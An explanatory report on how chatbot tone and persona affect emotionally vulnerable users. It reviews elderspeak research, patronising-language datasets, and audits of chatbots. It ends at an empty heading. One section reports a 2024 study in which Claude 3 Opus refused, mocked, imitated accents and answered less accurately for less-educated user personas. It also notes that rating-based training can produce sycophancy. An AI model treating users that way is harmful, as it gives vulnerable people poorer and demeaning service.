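# How a chatbot's tone and persona affect emotionally vulnerable users

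## What tone and persona are, and how their effects are measured

Many people now talk to chatbots about illness, grief, loneliness and fear. The way a chatbot replies can help or hurt these people, whatever information it gives. Tone is the attitude towards the user that a chatbot conveys through its wording and, if it has one, its voice. Persona is the stable character a chatbot presents through its name, role, manner and sometimes a face and voice.

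The following message and three possible replies, all invented, show the difference tone makes. Someone types: "My biopsy result came on Monday and I've hardly slept since. I don't think I can face the clinic on Thursday."

- Patronising: "Oh, sweetheart! Let's take a nice deep breath together. You can ring the clinic and ask for another day, and you can bring somebody with you. See? Not so scary!"
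- Curt: "Ring the clinic and ask for another day. You can bring somebody with you."
- Respectful: "That sounds like a very hard week. You can ring the clinic and ask for another day, and you can bring somebody with you. Would either of those make Thursday easier?"

All three replies give the same advice, and a fact-checker would pass each of them. The first is patronising, meaning that it addresses the patient as less capable than they are, often with kind intent. It uses a pet name and suggests a breathing exercise nobody requested. Researchers call a similar way of speaking to older people elderspeak. The curt reply doesn't mention the sleepless nights, while the respectful one acknowledges them and leaves the decision to the patient.

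Tone can change from one message to the next, while a persona persists, and each affects the other. Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun (2026) argue in *Mental Health Chatbots* that a warm phrase can seem sincere or patronising depending on whether the chatbot remembers what the user told it, paces its replies sensibly and keeps a consistent persona. If they are right, nobody can fully judge tone from a single line.

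### Vulnerability as a group and as a state

An emotionally vulnerable user is someone more likely to be harmed by a badly judged reply because of distress, mental illness, isolation, youth, dependence or serious illness. Some of these conditions last for years and define identifiable groups, while others, such as distress after bad news, start suddenly and pass within days.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week trial with 981 American adults and asked about their lasting traits at the start. People who had a stronger tendency to become attached to others, or who avoided their own emotions, were more likely to be lonely at the end. Those who had already used companion chatbots (for friendship, romance or emotional support) tended to end the trial more dependent on its chatbot. These correlations are exploratory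 and useful mainly for deciding whom to study next.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for vulnerability in the conversation instead, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a sister project by the same teams at OpenAI and MIT. Their software flagged a conversation as vulnerable when it showed openness about struggles or sensitive emotions, so the same person could be flagged in one conversation and not in the next.

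A chatbot often has little besides the conversation to judge a user's state by. An assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Even if it knew which risk groups a user belonged to, that would be a poor substitute. A 75-year-old may only want a bus timetable, while a healthy 30-year-old who is in no risk group, but whose father died that morning, may be in a worse state than people who are in one.

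Many users are emotionally vulnerable. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study that found a share of nearly a third, but it covered only adults who already use generative AI, and it also counted coping advice and other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason. About 18% of adults do so to get information they are uncomfortable talking about, and a condescending answer could be especially harmful to them.

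### Where a deployed chatbot's tone comes from

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model can produce almost any tone found in that text. Developers, deploying companies and users then narrow the range, roughly in the following order.

Training on human ratings shapes a chatbot's tone. People compare or score alternative replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds they prefer. If raters prefer warm replies, the model becomes warmer even if nobody instructs it to be warm. The same process can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth. Phang and colleagues point to emerging evidence that models learn to flatter and mirror users because doing so raises their ratings. A rater scoring a single reply at a desk is also in a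 very different situation from a frightened person two hours into a conversation.

The developer's written guidelines shape that training. OpenAI intended the first public draft of its guidelines, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), partly as instructions for the data labelers whose work feeds the rating process. A later version set the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, describes how Anthropic uses a written "constitution" to train traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness into its Claude models.

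OpenAI deliberately makes this default easy to change. Companies and users can shift tone and style without asking explicitly, through how the conversation develops, while only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. Trained behaviour can also depart from the guidelines by accident, because training lags behind revisions to the text, sometimes produces behaviour the developer did not intend, and cannot cover every situation users bring.

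Next, the company that deploys the model, such as a hospital or an app maker, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that users normally don't see. The prompt can give the chatbot a name and a role, such as coach or nurse, and a few sentences can change its manner. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, two groups used the same ChatGPT voice mode with the same two voices, and only the prompt differed. One prompt described the chatbot as "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and included an instruction to reflect the user's emotions. The other called for a "formal, composed, and efficient" manner and a neutral tone regardless of the user's emotions. The researchers used a language model to classify the replies. On average, 43% of replies under the first prompt showed empathy, compared with 29% under the second.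 The formal version also failed to offer support more often (13% of replies, compared with 8%).

Users also shape a chatbot's tone and persona. Many products let them write custom instructions, such as a request for bluntness or a nickname, and have a memory that carries details from old conversations into new ones. Chatbots also tend to mirror the sentiment of the messages they receive, as Fang and colleagues note from earlier research, so a question asked in despair may get a gloomier answer than the same question asked calmly.

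Depending on the system, a chatbot's voice is either added after the text is written or generated together with the words. Phang and colleagues describe both arrangements in ChatGPT as of late 2024. In the older one, software transcribed the user's speech, a text model wrote a reply, and another program read it aloud. In the newer one, a single model took in and produced audio, so pace and intonation were part of the reply it generated. A sentence that looks neutral in a transcript can therefore sound bored or sing-song when spoken.

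*Perceptions and Opinions of Patients About Mental Health Chatbots* (Abd-Alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies from before late 2019, and in 32 of them the chatbot followed predefined rules or a decision tree. A clinic could read a scripted chatbot's every line before launch and remove unwanted terms such as "sweetie". The drawback was repetitive replies, which seven studies reported. A language model generates new replies during the conversation, so a company can only sample likely ones in advance. The older research still shows how people react to a given line, but not how often a current chatbot would produce it.

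### Study designs

The simplest way to study tone is to show people prepared replies and ask for ratings. Moshirpour and colleagues have proposed a careful version of this but have not yet published results. Two groups would use a scripted mental health chatbot that gives identical coping advice. One script adds validation, reflective listening and follow-up questions, while the other sticks to plain problem-solving. Participants would first rate how warm and caring the chatbot felt, to confirm that the scripts differ in tone, and then how empathetic and trustworthy it seemed. Since only the phrasing varies, any reliable difference in ratings between the groups must come from it.

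The controlled design limits what the study can show. For safety, it excludes anyone in active crisis, though tone might matter most for these people. It plans for about 25 people per group, so a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only a large difference, around 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings given minutes after a conversation also provide little evidence about how participants will feel over the following month.

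Randomised trials can follow people for longer. Researchers assign participants by chance to different versions of a chatbot, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the version. Fang and colleagues combined three modes (text, neutral voice, engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation topic and asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Average loneliness fell over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the fall. Heavier users ended up lonelier, but because the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, it is unclear whether chatting caused the loneliness or loneliness caused the chatting. The final analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They were only moderately lonely on average at the start, so serious harm to a few very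 distressed people would barely have changed the results.

Company logs cover far more people in natural use. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. One classifier checks whether the assistant called the user "honey", "sweetie" or something similar. The resulting count of pet names is useful, but it doesn't show whether the user asked for them or minded.

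Usage logs can also be misleading, because users choose how they use a product. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional cues that Phang and colleagues looked for appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the randomised trial, text conversations were more emotional than voice conversations. The most likely explanation is that people who choose voice differ from people randomly assigned to it, or want it for different things. The units also differed between the two papers, with one count based on conversations and the other on messages, which may explain part of the reversal.

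Audits test a chatbot without human users. Researchers write messages from an imaginary person in distress, or have a second language model play that person, and score the chatbot's replies. They can repeat the test hundreds of times, compare products and try situations, such as a suicidal crisis, that no ethics board would let them put a volunteer in. OpenAI publishes test scenarios of this general kind for checking its models against its own guidelines. An audit is the right tool for finding out what a chatbot does, but it gives no evidence of how a real person would take the reply. When another model does the scoring, the results also depend on what that model rates as kind.

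In an interview, a participant can explain which word hurt and what they did next, and can raise something the researchers didn't think to ask about. But interviewees are few and they volunteer, so researchers can't tell from their accounts how common a reaction is. Interviewees can also be wrong about why they felt as they did.

### Four outcomes that can move apart

Studies of tone often report that one version of a chatbot "worked better". That can mean that people liked it more, told it more about themselves, felt better afterwards or were more willing to seek help from a person. Improvement on one of these measures is weak evidence of improvement on the others.

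The trial by Fang and colleagues shows how far measures of a chatbot's effects can diverge. Participants spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day, and the least with text, 4.4 minutes, though time spent is only a rough sign of liking. Yet the text group disclosed the most about themselves, and at equal usage they finished slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than either voice group. Loneliness and dependence also diverged in one comparison, where participants whose daily prompts were personal ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything.

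The engaging and formal voices responded to people in clearly different ways, but at equal usage their effects on loneliness differed by only about a hundredth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. For an average adult chatting five or six minutes a day, the voice's manner hardly mattered to loneliness. This result is less reassuring about people in acute distress, and it offers no reassurance about the effect of a single humiliating reply.

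Seeking human help is the hardest of the four to measure, and none of the trial's four main scales captured it. The socialising scale asked how many friends and relatives participants had seen or could call on for help, but not whether they had sought help, for example by ringing a doctor or confiding in a sister. The researchers also counted how often the chatbot suggested socialising with other people, which measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than the participants'.

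The gap matters most for young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), a national survey from the research institute RAND, found that about a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 use chatbots for mental health advice. The Washington Times (2026) gave the figure as 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and reported that most of these young people had told nobody. A chatbot they like and confide in might make it easier to approach a parent or a counsellor, or might make doing so seem unnecessary. Researchers cannot tell which happens from ratings of the chatbot; they would have to record whom the young people talked to afterwards.

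## Pet names, baby talk and other patronising address

Elderspeak is a way of talking, similar to baby talk, that carers, shop staff and relatives often use with older people. Researchers first described it in American nursing homes in 1981. It is among the most studied kinds of patronising language, so it is the best starting point for judging what happens when a chatbot calls a patient "sweetie", although nearly all of the evidence comes from human speakers.

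Shaw and Gordon (2021), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles and sorted the features of elderspeak by whether the speaker seems to want to show care, keep control or help the listener understand. The table shows an invented instruction, "Please take the tablet after breakfast, because it can irritate an empty stomach", with one feature changed at a time.

| Feature | The instruction with that feature |
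|---|---|
| Simplified grammar | "Please take the tablet after breakfast. It can irritate an empty stomach." |
| Endearment | "Please take the tablet after breakfast, sweetie, because it can irritate an empty stomach." |
| "We" for "you" | "We take our tablet after breakfast, because it can irritate an empty stomach." |
| Childish word | "Please take the tablet after breakfast, because it can irritate an empty tummy." |
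| Minimiser | "Just take the little tablet after breakfast, because it can irritate an empty stomach." |
| Tag question | "You'll take the tablet after breakfast, won't you? It can irritate an empty stomach." |
| Request as a favour to the speaker | "Take the tablet after breakfast for me, because it can irritate an empty stomach." |
| Needless praise | "What a clever question! Please take the tablet after breakfast, because it can irritate an empty stomach." |
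| Sing-song delivery | The original words, spoken slowly and at a high pitch that swoops up and down |

Speakers usually combine several of these: "Let's just take our little tablet after breakfast, sweetie, so we don't get a sore tummy. Good job!" Of 80 exchanges between staff and residents in US nursing homes, 69% contained "we" in place of "you", 53% contained pet names or similar diminutives, and almost half contained tag questions. Carers vary widely in how much elderspeak they use, from 4% to 99% of what they said in one set of recordings of residents being bathed.

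Pet-like address means speaking to an adult as one might to a pet or small child, with pet names, cooing or praise for trivial acts. It overlaps heavily with the caring features of elderspeak, and Shaw and Gordon note that people speak similarly to infants, pets and romantic partners. Elderspeak researchers have not treated pet-like address as a separate category, so the evidence comes from studies of endearments, praise and sing-song pitch.

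### Why speakers do it

Communication accommodation theory holds that people adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to. This usually helps, as when a doctor avoids jargon with a patient. Ryan, Giles and colleagues applied the idea to old age in *Psycholinguistic and social psychological components of communication by and with the elderly* (1986), and the result became the communication predicament model of ageing.

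In the model, a speaker notices white hair or a wheelchair and assumes the person is dependent and not very competent. The speaker then simplifies and exaggerates their speech more than the person needs, which researchers call overaccommodation. The older person usually dislikes it, and the two have less reason to talk again. Neither has learned anything that contradicts the stereotype, so the next conversation begins from the same assumption.

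Susan Kemper, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, asked young adults to give map directions to older listeners. The listeners gave no sign of difficulty and did not ask anyone to slow down or repeat anything, but the young speakers shifted into elderspeak anyway, according to *Elderspeak*, a University of Kansas explainer written with Kemper. The listeners found the right places on the map but worried that they had misunderstood, apparently because they had been spoken to as if they were confused.

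Patronising address may also make bystanders think less of the listener, even though the speaker chose the words. In *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, Balsis and Carpenter asked 188 observers to judge people using and receiving elderspeak, and the observers viewed both negatively.

Carers use more elderspeak with residents who have greater physical and cognitive impairments, so they are responding partly to something real and not only to stereotypes, even if they respond badly. They must also get people washed, dressed and medicated without seeming to order them about. "Stand up now" sounds harsh, and "Stand up a minute, would you, sweetie?" gives the same order more gently. Kristine Williams, a nurse gerontologist, similarly says in KFF Health News' *The New Old Age* that elderspeak can be bossy and that "honey" or "dearie" softens it. If Williams is right, a chatbot may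 still give orders after its developer removes "sweetie" from its replies.

The predicament model describes how the cycle works, but *Expanding the conversation*, a paper on person-centred communication, criticises it for giving no guidance on how to break it. The model also needs some adapting for chatbots. A text chatbot can't see white hair, but a stated age, or a system prompt that describes the users as frail seniors, could plausibly trigger the same stereotype. With a system prompt, the stereotype would be in place before the user typed anything.

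### How older listeners judge it

Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed two videos to 45 patients in a German hospital, who had an average age of 82 and did not have dementia. The videos showed the same care situations and differed only in whether the nurse used neutral speech or elderspeak. Forty patients preferred neutral speech, one preferred elderspeak and four had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I feel treated disrespectfully" averaged 1.2 for neutral speech and 4.0 for elderspeak.

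Nine of these patients gave warmth or likeability as a reason for preferring the neutral nurse, even though carers use endearments to sound warm. One recalled that a nurse had called her "my princess" the week before, which she described as completely inappropriate. Others accepted "my dear", but only from a nurse they had known for a long time, and one patient pointed out that people in the region say it to everybody. The video combined endearments, "we" for "you", exaggerated delivery and the informal German form of "you", so the ratings can't show which of these features patients disliked.

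*Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) tested individual features of elderspeak. In the study, 31 older adults rated 41 clips of real hospital dementia care from 1 to 5. Neutral clips averaged 1.7 for patronising, while clips with a feature of elderspeak averaged between 2.1 and 2.9, depending on the feature. The raters found ten of the eleven features significantly more patronising and less respectful than neutral speech. Exaggerated praise was the exception, unless the nurse delivered it in an exaggerated voice. These differences are moderate, but the raters were overhearing nurses talk to somebody else, which may hurt less than being spoken to that way.

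Some older people like elderspeak. Shaw and Gordon cite a study in which patients without cognitive impairment at a rehabilitation hospital preferred exaggerated intonation to normal speech. They also cite fieldwork in New Zealand care homes, where residents said elderspeak helped them build real relationships with staff. People who value being looked after tend to mind it less, as do people who know the speaker well. Nursing home residents also object less than older people living at home, though perhaps only because they are used to it.

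In experiments with both young and older adults, the young adults generally rated elderspeak as more patronising. A company that tests its chatbot's manner on young online volunteers could therefore overestimate how much older users will object.

### Resistance to care in dementia

People with advanced dementia often can't fill in a rating scale, so researchers watch what they do. The usual measure is resistance to care, which includes turning away, screaming and saying no while a carer tries to wash, dress or feed someone. *A Case Study of Resistiveness to Care and Elderspeak* (Cunningham and Williams, 2007) found a strong correlation between elderspeak and resistance in a single resident. Williams then led a larger study of 20 residents and 80 filmed interactions. The team coded the films frame by frame, recording whether staff were using elderspeak, talking normally or staying silent,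 and when residents resisted (University of Kansas Medical Center, *Baby Talk is NOT for Older Adults*).

The probability that residents resisted care was 0.55 when staff used elderspeak, 0.36 when they were silent and 0.26 when they used normal adult talk, according to HealthDay's *Don't Treat Alzheimer's Patients Like Children*. Elderspeak seemed to be worse than no talk at all, which suggests that residents weren't simply objecting to being washed. But nobody assigned the staff to speak one way or the other, and a carer may well start cooing because a resident is already upset. Normal talk was also infrequent in the films, as Pedagogy Education's *Elderspeak Communication* notes in its account of the paper, so the 0.26 figure is based on fewer examples than the figure for elderspeak.

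*A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) tested whether elderspeak causes residents with dementia to resist care. Researchers randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to receive training or not, and filmed 42 staff-resident pairs, drawn from 29 staff and 27 residents. In three one-hour sessions, staff learned to notice elderspeak and replace it. Elderspeak fell by 13.6 percentage points from an average of 34.6%, and resistance fell by 15.3 points from 35.7%. Most of both improvements remained three months later.

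Randomisation supports the claim that training reduced elderspeak, but the link between less elderspeak and less resistance is only a correlation within the trial. That association is also modest. In the researchers' model, a 10-point fall in elderspeak went with a fall of about 4 points in resistance. Training cut elderspeak by about 12 points, which would correspond to roughly 5 points less resistance, a third of the total fall. Some of the rest may be regression to the mean, since residents who happened to resist a lot in the first film would probably have resisted less in the next one anyway.

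*Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in 88 care encounters between 16 patients and 53 nursing staff at one Midwestern hospital. Nearly all the encounters (96.6%) contained some elderspeak, and patients rejected care in almost half. When the share of elderspeak was 15 percentage points lower, the odds of rejection were 62% lower, after adjustment for pain, length of stay and gender. That would be the difference between a 50% chance of rejection and a chance of about 28%. The confidence interval is wide because there were only 16 patients. One unit less pain had an effect of about the same size.

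Shaw, Gordon and colleagues (2025) then examined each feature separately in *The Iowa Coding Scheme for Elderspeak (ICodE)* and linked eight of the eleven to rejection of care. This adds detail more than independent support, because the paper reports the same numbers of hospital observations and older raters as the group's two earlier reports, and very probably draws on the same people.

The studies are fairly good evidence that elderspeak provokes some resistance in people with dementia, though their samples are small and they come largely from one network of researchers in the American Midwest. The trial is the strongest of them, but it randomised training in a whole way of speaking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "sweetie".

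### Which features help and which harm

García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, a perspective article in *npj Dementia*, objects to rejecting elderspeak wholesale. García accepts that it often comes across as patronising but argues that some of its features help people understand or connect, and that carers who drop every adjustment could leave older people worse off. The article reports no new data and relies on earlier experiments, the best of which separate helpful features from harmful ones.

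Kemper and Tamara Harden ran the most informative set of experiments in 1999, again using directions on a map. Simplifying the grammar improved older listeners' comprehension. Repeating and expanding the instructions and checking that the listener had followed also helped, but combining all of these methods brought no further gain. Exaggerated delivery, with a high pitch, long pauses and drawn-out vowels, did not help, and adding it to the simplified grammar removed that grammar's benefit.

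In another experiment, older adults who received instructions in a high, loud, slow voice did worse at a puzzle that involved arranging blocks into a pattern. They were also the only group whose level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose afterwards. By contrast, ordinary emphasis on the important word, which people routinely use with listeners of any age, improved recall in two studies that Shaw and Gordon review.

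Breaking up nested clauses helps listeners, but shortening sentences without making them less complex does little. The University of Kansas explainer splits a sentence about a late lunch, an upset stomach and a missed class into three plain statements without losing any content. Simpler words may not help a healthy older person, who typically knows more words than a young adult but takes longer to process them. García suggests speaking more slowly to such listeners, and also using easier words with people who have dementia. However, very slow speech makes it harder to hold on to the main point.

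García's main theoretical claim is that listeners judge the features of speech together. Short, clear sentences seem like help with a task when the voice is neutral, but like a judgement of the listener's mental ability when it is sing-song. *Talking to older adults*, a plain-language companion piece, contrasts "Please lift your arm so I can check your blood pressure" with "Okay sweetie, let's lift our arm now, nice and easy". Both requests are easy to follow, but only the second treats the patient as a child.

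This fits the map experiments well, but the hospital clips only partly support it. In the clips, an exaggerated voice made praise seem more patronising and pet names less respectful, but it made short words seem less patronising. Nine of the other ten features, including pet names, also drew worse ratings than neutral speech even without an exaggerated voice.

Much of the disagreement over elderspeak is about what the word covers. *Words and Language Matter*, a paper on language in healthcare, recommends avoiding all elderspeak, while García wants to keep parts of it. But the paper uses Shaw and Gordon's definition, which limits the word to childish vocabulary and exaggerated delivery and treats simpler grammar, repetition and normal emphasis as ordinary good communication. Most of what García wants to keep falls outside that definition, so the paper's recommendation doesn't rule it out.

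García proposes that exaggerated intonation and very directive phrasing, which may insult someone in early dementia, can become necessary later to hold attention or calm distress. This is possible, but it is still a hypothesis. The studies of resistance to care give reason for caution, since residents and patients who already had dementia resisted care more when addressed in elderspeak. A trial comparing people at different stages of dementia could test the hypothesis.

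### Elderspeak from a chatbot

*Warm but Redundant?* (2026), a paper presented at the annual conference of the International Communication Association, tested elderspeak in a voice chatbot that tried to correct false health beliefs. It reports two online experiments in China, one with 473 older adults and one with 914 people from the general population. Both experiments varied whether the chatbot used elderspeak, how old its voice sounded, and whether the voice was masculine or feminine. Each participant heard only one of the eight combinations, so if the groups were similar in size, each combination had about 59 listeners in the older sample and 114 in the general one.

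Elderspeak made the chatbot seem warmer and strengthened emotional connection, but it also made the information seem more redundant and made the chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs. Feminine voices and middle-aged voices had the same mixed effect. If the script stayed the same across voices, as the crossed design implies, then how redundant the information seemed must have depended partly on the voice. Perhaps these voices sounded like those of people who tell listeners things they already know.

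This is a problem for a health chatbot, because a user may like it and feel close to it while still believing that antibiotics cure colds. The finding is provisional, since the conference abstract gives no effect sizes and the analyses testing whether redundancy explains the weaker correction were still under way. The abstract also doesn't separate older participants' reactions from those of other participants, although its title refers to a comparison of generations. A limited search turned up no full paper.

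The result on warmth seems to contradict the German study, in which several patients found the neutral nurse warmer. Culture and language could explain the difference, since forms of address that irritate patients in a German ward may be ordinary courtesy in Chinese. The study designs also differ. Friedland and colleagues showed every patient both versions, while the Chinese participants had nothing to compare their chatbot with. A person can also find a voice friendly and still feel talked down to, and the abstract doesn't report whether listeners felt patronised.

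"Elderspeak" in these experiments also combined several features of speech. The same limited search found no study that isolates the effect of endearments or pet-like address when a chatbot or care robot uses them. The count of pet names in ChatGPT conversations, described earlier, shows only that researchers can detect them. Any conclusion about a machine calling someone "sweetie" therefore has to be inferred from human care.

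It is reasonable to apply some of the research on elderspeak to text chatbots. Many of the early studies used written scripts containing pet names, "we" for "you" and phrases such as "now, now", and readers rated the carers who used them as less respectful, less competent and less warm. Shaw and Gordon count the written format as a weakness because nobody knows how well a script represents speech. But a script is closer to a text chatbot's messages than a nursing home recording would be. The scripts still depicted human carers, and some of the raters were young adults.

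The conditions under which older people accept pet names seem harder for a chatbot to meet. Friedland's patients would accept "my dear" from a nurse they knew and trusted, and an older woman quoted by the University of Kansas Medical Center considers "honey" and "sweetie" fine from a loved one but belittling from a stranger. A health chatbot is a stranger in its first conversation with a user. Someone who has used the same companion chatbot for a year, or has asked it to use a nickname, is in a different position, but the care studies provide little evidence about such cases.

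"We" also needs care. "We can go through the options together" describes what the user and the chatbot are about to do. In "Have we taken our tablets?", "we" can only mean the user, since a chatbot takes no tablets, and the question is patronising, as it is when a nurse asks it.

The resistance studies apply least well to chatbots, because a chatbot doesn't provide physical care such as undressing, and an offended user can close the window. The nearest equivalent to pushing a carer away might be ignoring sound advice or not coming back, and the care studies measured neither. Researchers have recorded similar speech to younger patients during painful procedures, but Shaw and Gordon say its effects on people who aren't old still need study. A 30-year-old whom a chatbot calls "sweetie" after a panic attack would have no reason to think her age was why. She might take it as kindness, or as a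 sign that the chatbot thinks she can't cope, and there is no good evidence on which is more likely.

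## Talking down after a user discloses something

A chatbot could talk down to users after they mention a disability, a diagnosis, how little schooling they had or what language they grew up speaking, as well as after they state their age. Its next answer may be simpler or more guarded than the one another person would get to the same question.

### How a disclosed fact changes the reply

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. Suppose a blind user asks how to set up a screen reader (software that reads text aloud) and then asks about a drug interaction. When the model answers the second question, the first is still in the input and changes which words the model is likely to produce.

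Some of that change is useful. A person who uses a screen reader may want a table turned into sentences, but using one is no reason to give them a shorter list of side effects.

*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons models might confuse the two. Web pages about assistive technology are mostly in plain language, so a model may learn to associate disability with simple prose. Human raters may prefer a gentle, simplified reply when the user has mentioned a disability, because it seems considerate. Safety training may teach models to treat disability as a reason for caution. The researchers did not examine any model's training data or inner workings, so these are only hypotheses.

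Memory features often store a disclosure without the user asking. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries automatically, and 35% of the users had health information in memory. A chatbot can also infer a fact that nobody stated. Taheri and colleagues interviewed a blind person who had never directly told ChatGPT about being blind and believed it had picked this up from uploaded transcripts.

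### Why kind wording is hard to detect

Patronising replies often contain no word that a filter could block. Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, collected 10,637 paragraphs about groups such as refugees, homeless people and disabled people from news stories in 20 countries. Annotators judged 995 of them patronising or condescending and sorted the offending passages into seven categories, which the researchers grouped under three roles a writer can adopt: saviour, expert and poet.

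A chatbot addresses people directly rather than describing them as a news story does, so the table adapts each category to a user who has mentioned depression and asked for help with a job application. The replies in the table are invented.

| Role and category | What the writer does | Invented chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
| Saviour: unbalanced power relations | Grants help or rights from a superior position | "You deserve a chance at a job too." |
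| Saviour: shallow solution | Offers a small gesture as the answer to a deep problem | "A gratitude list every morning will turn this around." |
| Expert: presupposition | Assumes something from a stereotype | "Full-time work will be too much, so let's find you something small." |
| Expert: authority voice | Explains people's own situation to them | "What people with depression really need is routine." |
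| Poet: metaphor | Dresses up or softens a difficulty | "Even the darkest cloud can water a garden." |
| Poet: compassion | Dwells on the person's suffering to arouse pity | "How heartbreaking to face those cold, endless forms in such pain." |
| Poet: "the poorer, the merrier" | Treats hardship as a source of virtue | "People with depression are so much deeper than everyone else." |

Every one of these replies is friendly on the surface. The dataset's definition excludes open hostility, which is easier to spot. Two trained annotators agreed only moderately on which paragraphs were patronising, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaving out the paragraphs either had marked as borderline raised kappa to 0.61.

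Software detected some categories less well than others. The best program scored about 71 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, while random guessing scored 33. It often caught unbalanced power relations, which tend to involve telltale words such as "us", "they" and "help". It scored only about 20 on passages that romanticise hardship, although human annotators agreed most about this category. The dataset had just 64 such passages to learn from. Judging whether a solution is shallow also takes some knowledge of the problem, which the programs of 2020 mostly lacked.

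Larger models have had similar difficulty with kind wording. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked four language models and 130 disabled people to rate 200 social media comments for toxicity from 1 to 10. One comment told its target to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart". Disabled raters gave it an average of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Only about half a dozen people rated each comment, so figures for single comments are rough, but three of the four models also underrated the ableist comments as a whole. (Ableism is prejudice against disabled people.)

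A model's ratings depend a good deal on what it is asked to rate. When the researchers asked about ableism instead of toxicity, GPT-4's average rating for the ableist comments rose from 6.28 to 7.73, slightly above the disabled raters' 7.15. Gemini's stayed low, at 5.49. A developer who screens replies only for toxicity will probably miss much of this language. Screening for ableism may catch more of it but also produce false alarms. Claude and Llama both overrated harmless comments, including one explaining why a word for people with dwarfism is a slur.

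### Mocking replies from a 2024 model

The most widely quoted figure on chatbots talking down to users comes from an MIT paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, both with and without a short biography before each question. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. Another, written in broken English, introduced Alexei, who had little schooling and came from a Russian village.

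The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of the annotated Claude responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models.

The 43.74% rate at which Claude talked down to less educated users may apply only to its refusals, not to all its answers. The researchers describe annotating responses "in the case of refusals", meaning those in which the model chose none of the options. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.0% from less educated Americans. If both groups asked the same number of questions, 43.74% of the refusals would be about 3% of all replies to less educated users. However, the exact denominator is unclear because some of the paper's examples do answer the question, including one in which Claude tells Alexei that "bar graph" is correct.

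When one less educated user asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to fishing, old cars and village life, and suggested a doctor. It answered the same question correctly for the other users. In another case, it imitated an accent ("I tink da monkey gonna learn"). The user biographies probably encouraged these replies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they had a language model write were caricatures, and Claude may have taken the exaggerated dialect as a cue to role-play.

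A more controlled comparison used biographies that differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated one, while GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama's results are a reason for caution about the method, because some of its loss must have come from having any biography in the prompt. Every biography in this comparison lowered its science score by 12 to 23 points, and it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one.

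Claude 3 Opus is long out of date, and a limited search found no repeat of the experiment on newer models. Later accounts have also overgeneralized the finding. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a follow-up on how models respond to stated and implied identity, describes condescension as a general tendency of the tested models, though the MIT team found it almost entirely in Claude.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), a related audit, gave GPT-4 and a Llama model 30 prompts for each of eight identity groups, which differed in age, gender or nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but tone and framing varied between groups. The differences in politeness had no consistent direction across the two models. The audit used non-sensitive requests and did not vary education, so it can't show whether the MIT result still holds.

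*Lost in Translation* (2026) examined how the fluency of a prompt's English affects the reply. The models mostly kept their own grammar sound when the user's was poor, unlike Claude with its mock accents. But prompts with weaker organisation and a narrower vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Someone who struggles to write English, or who writes incoherently because they are upset, could get a poorer answer even if nothing in it is insulting.

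### Lost content after a disability disclosure

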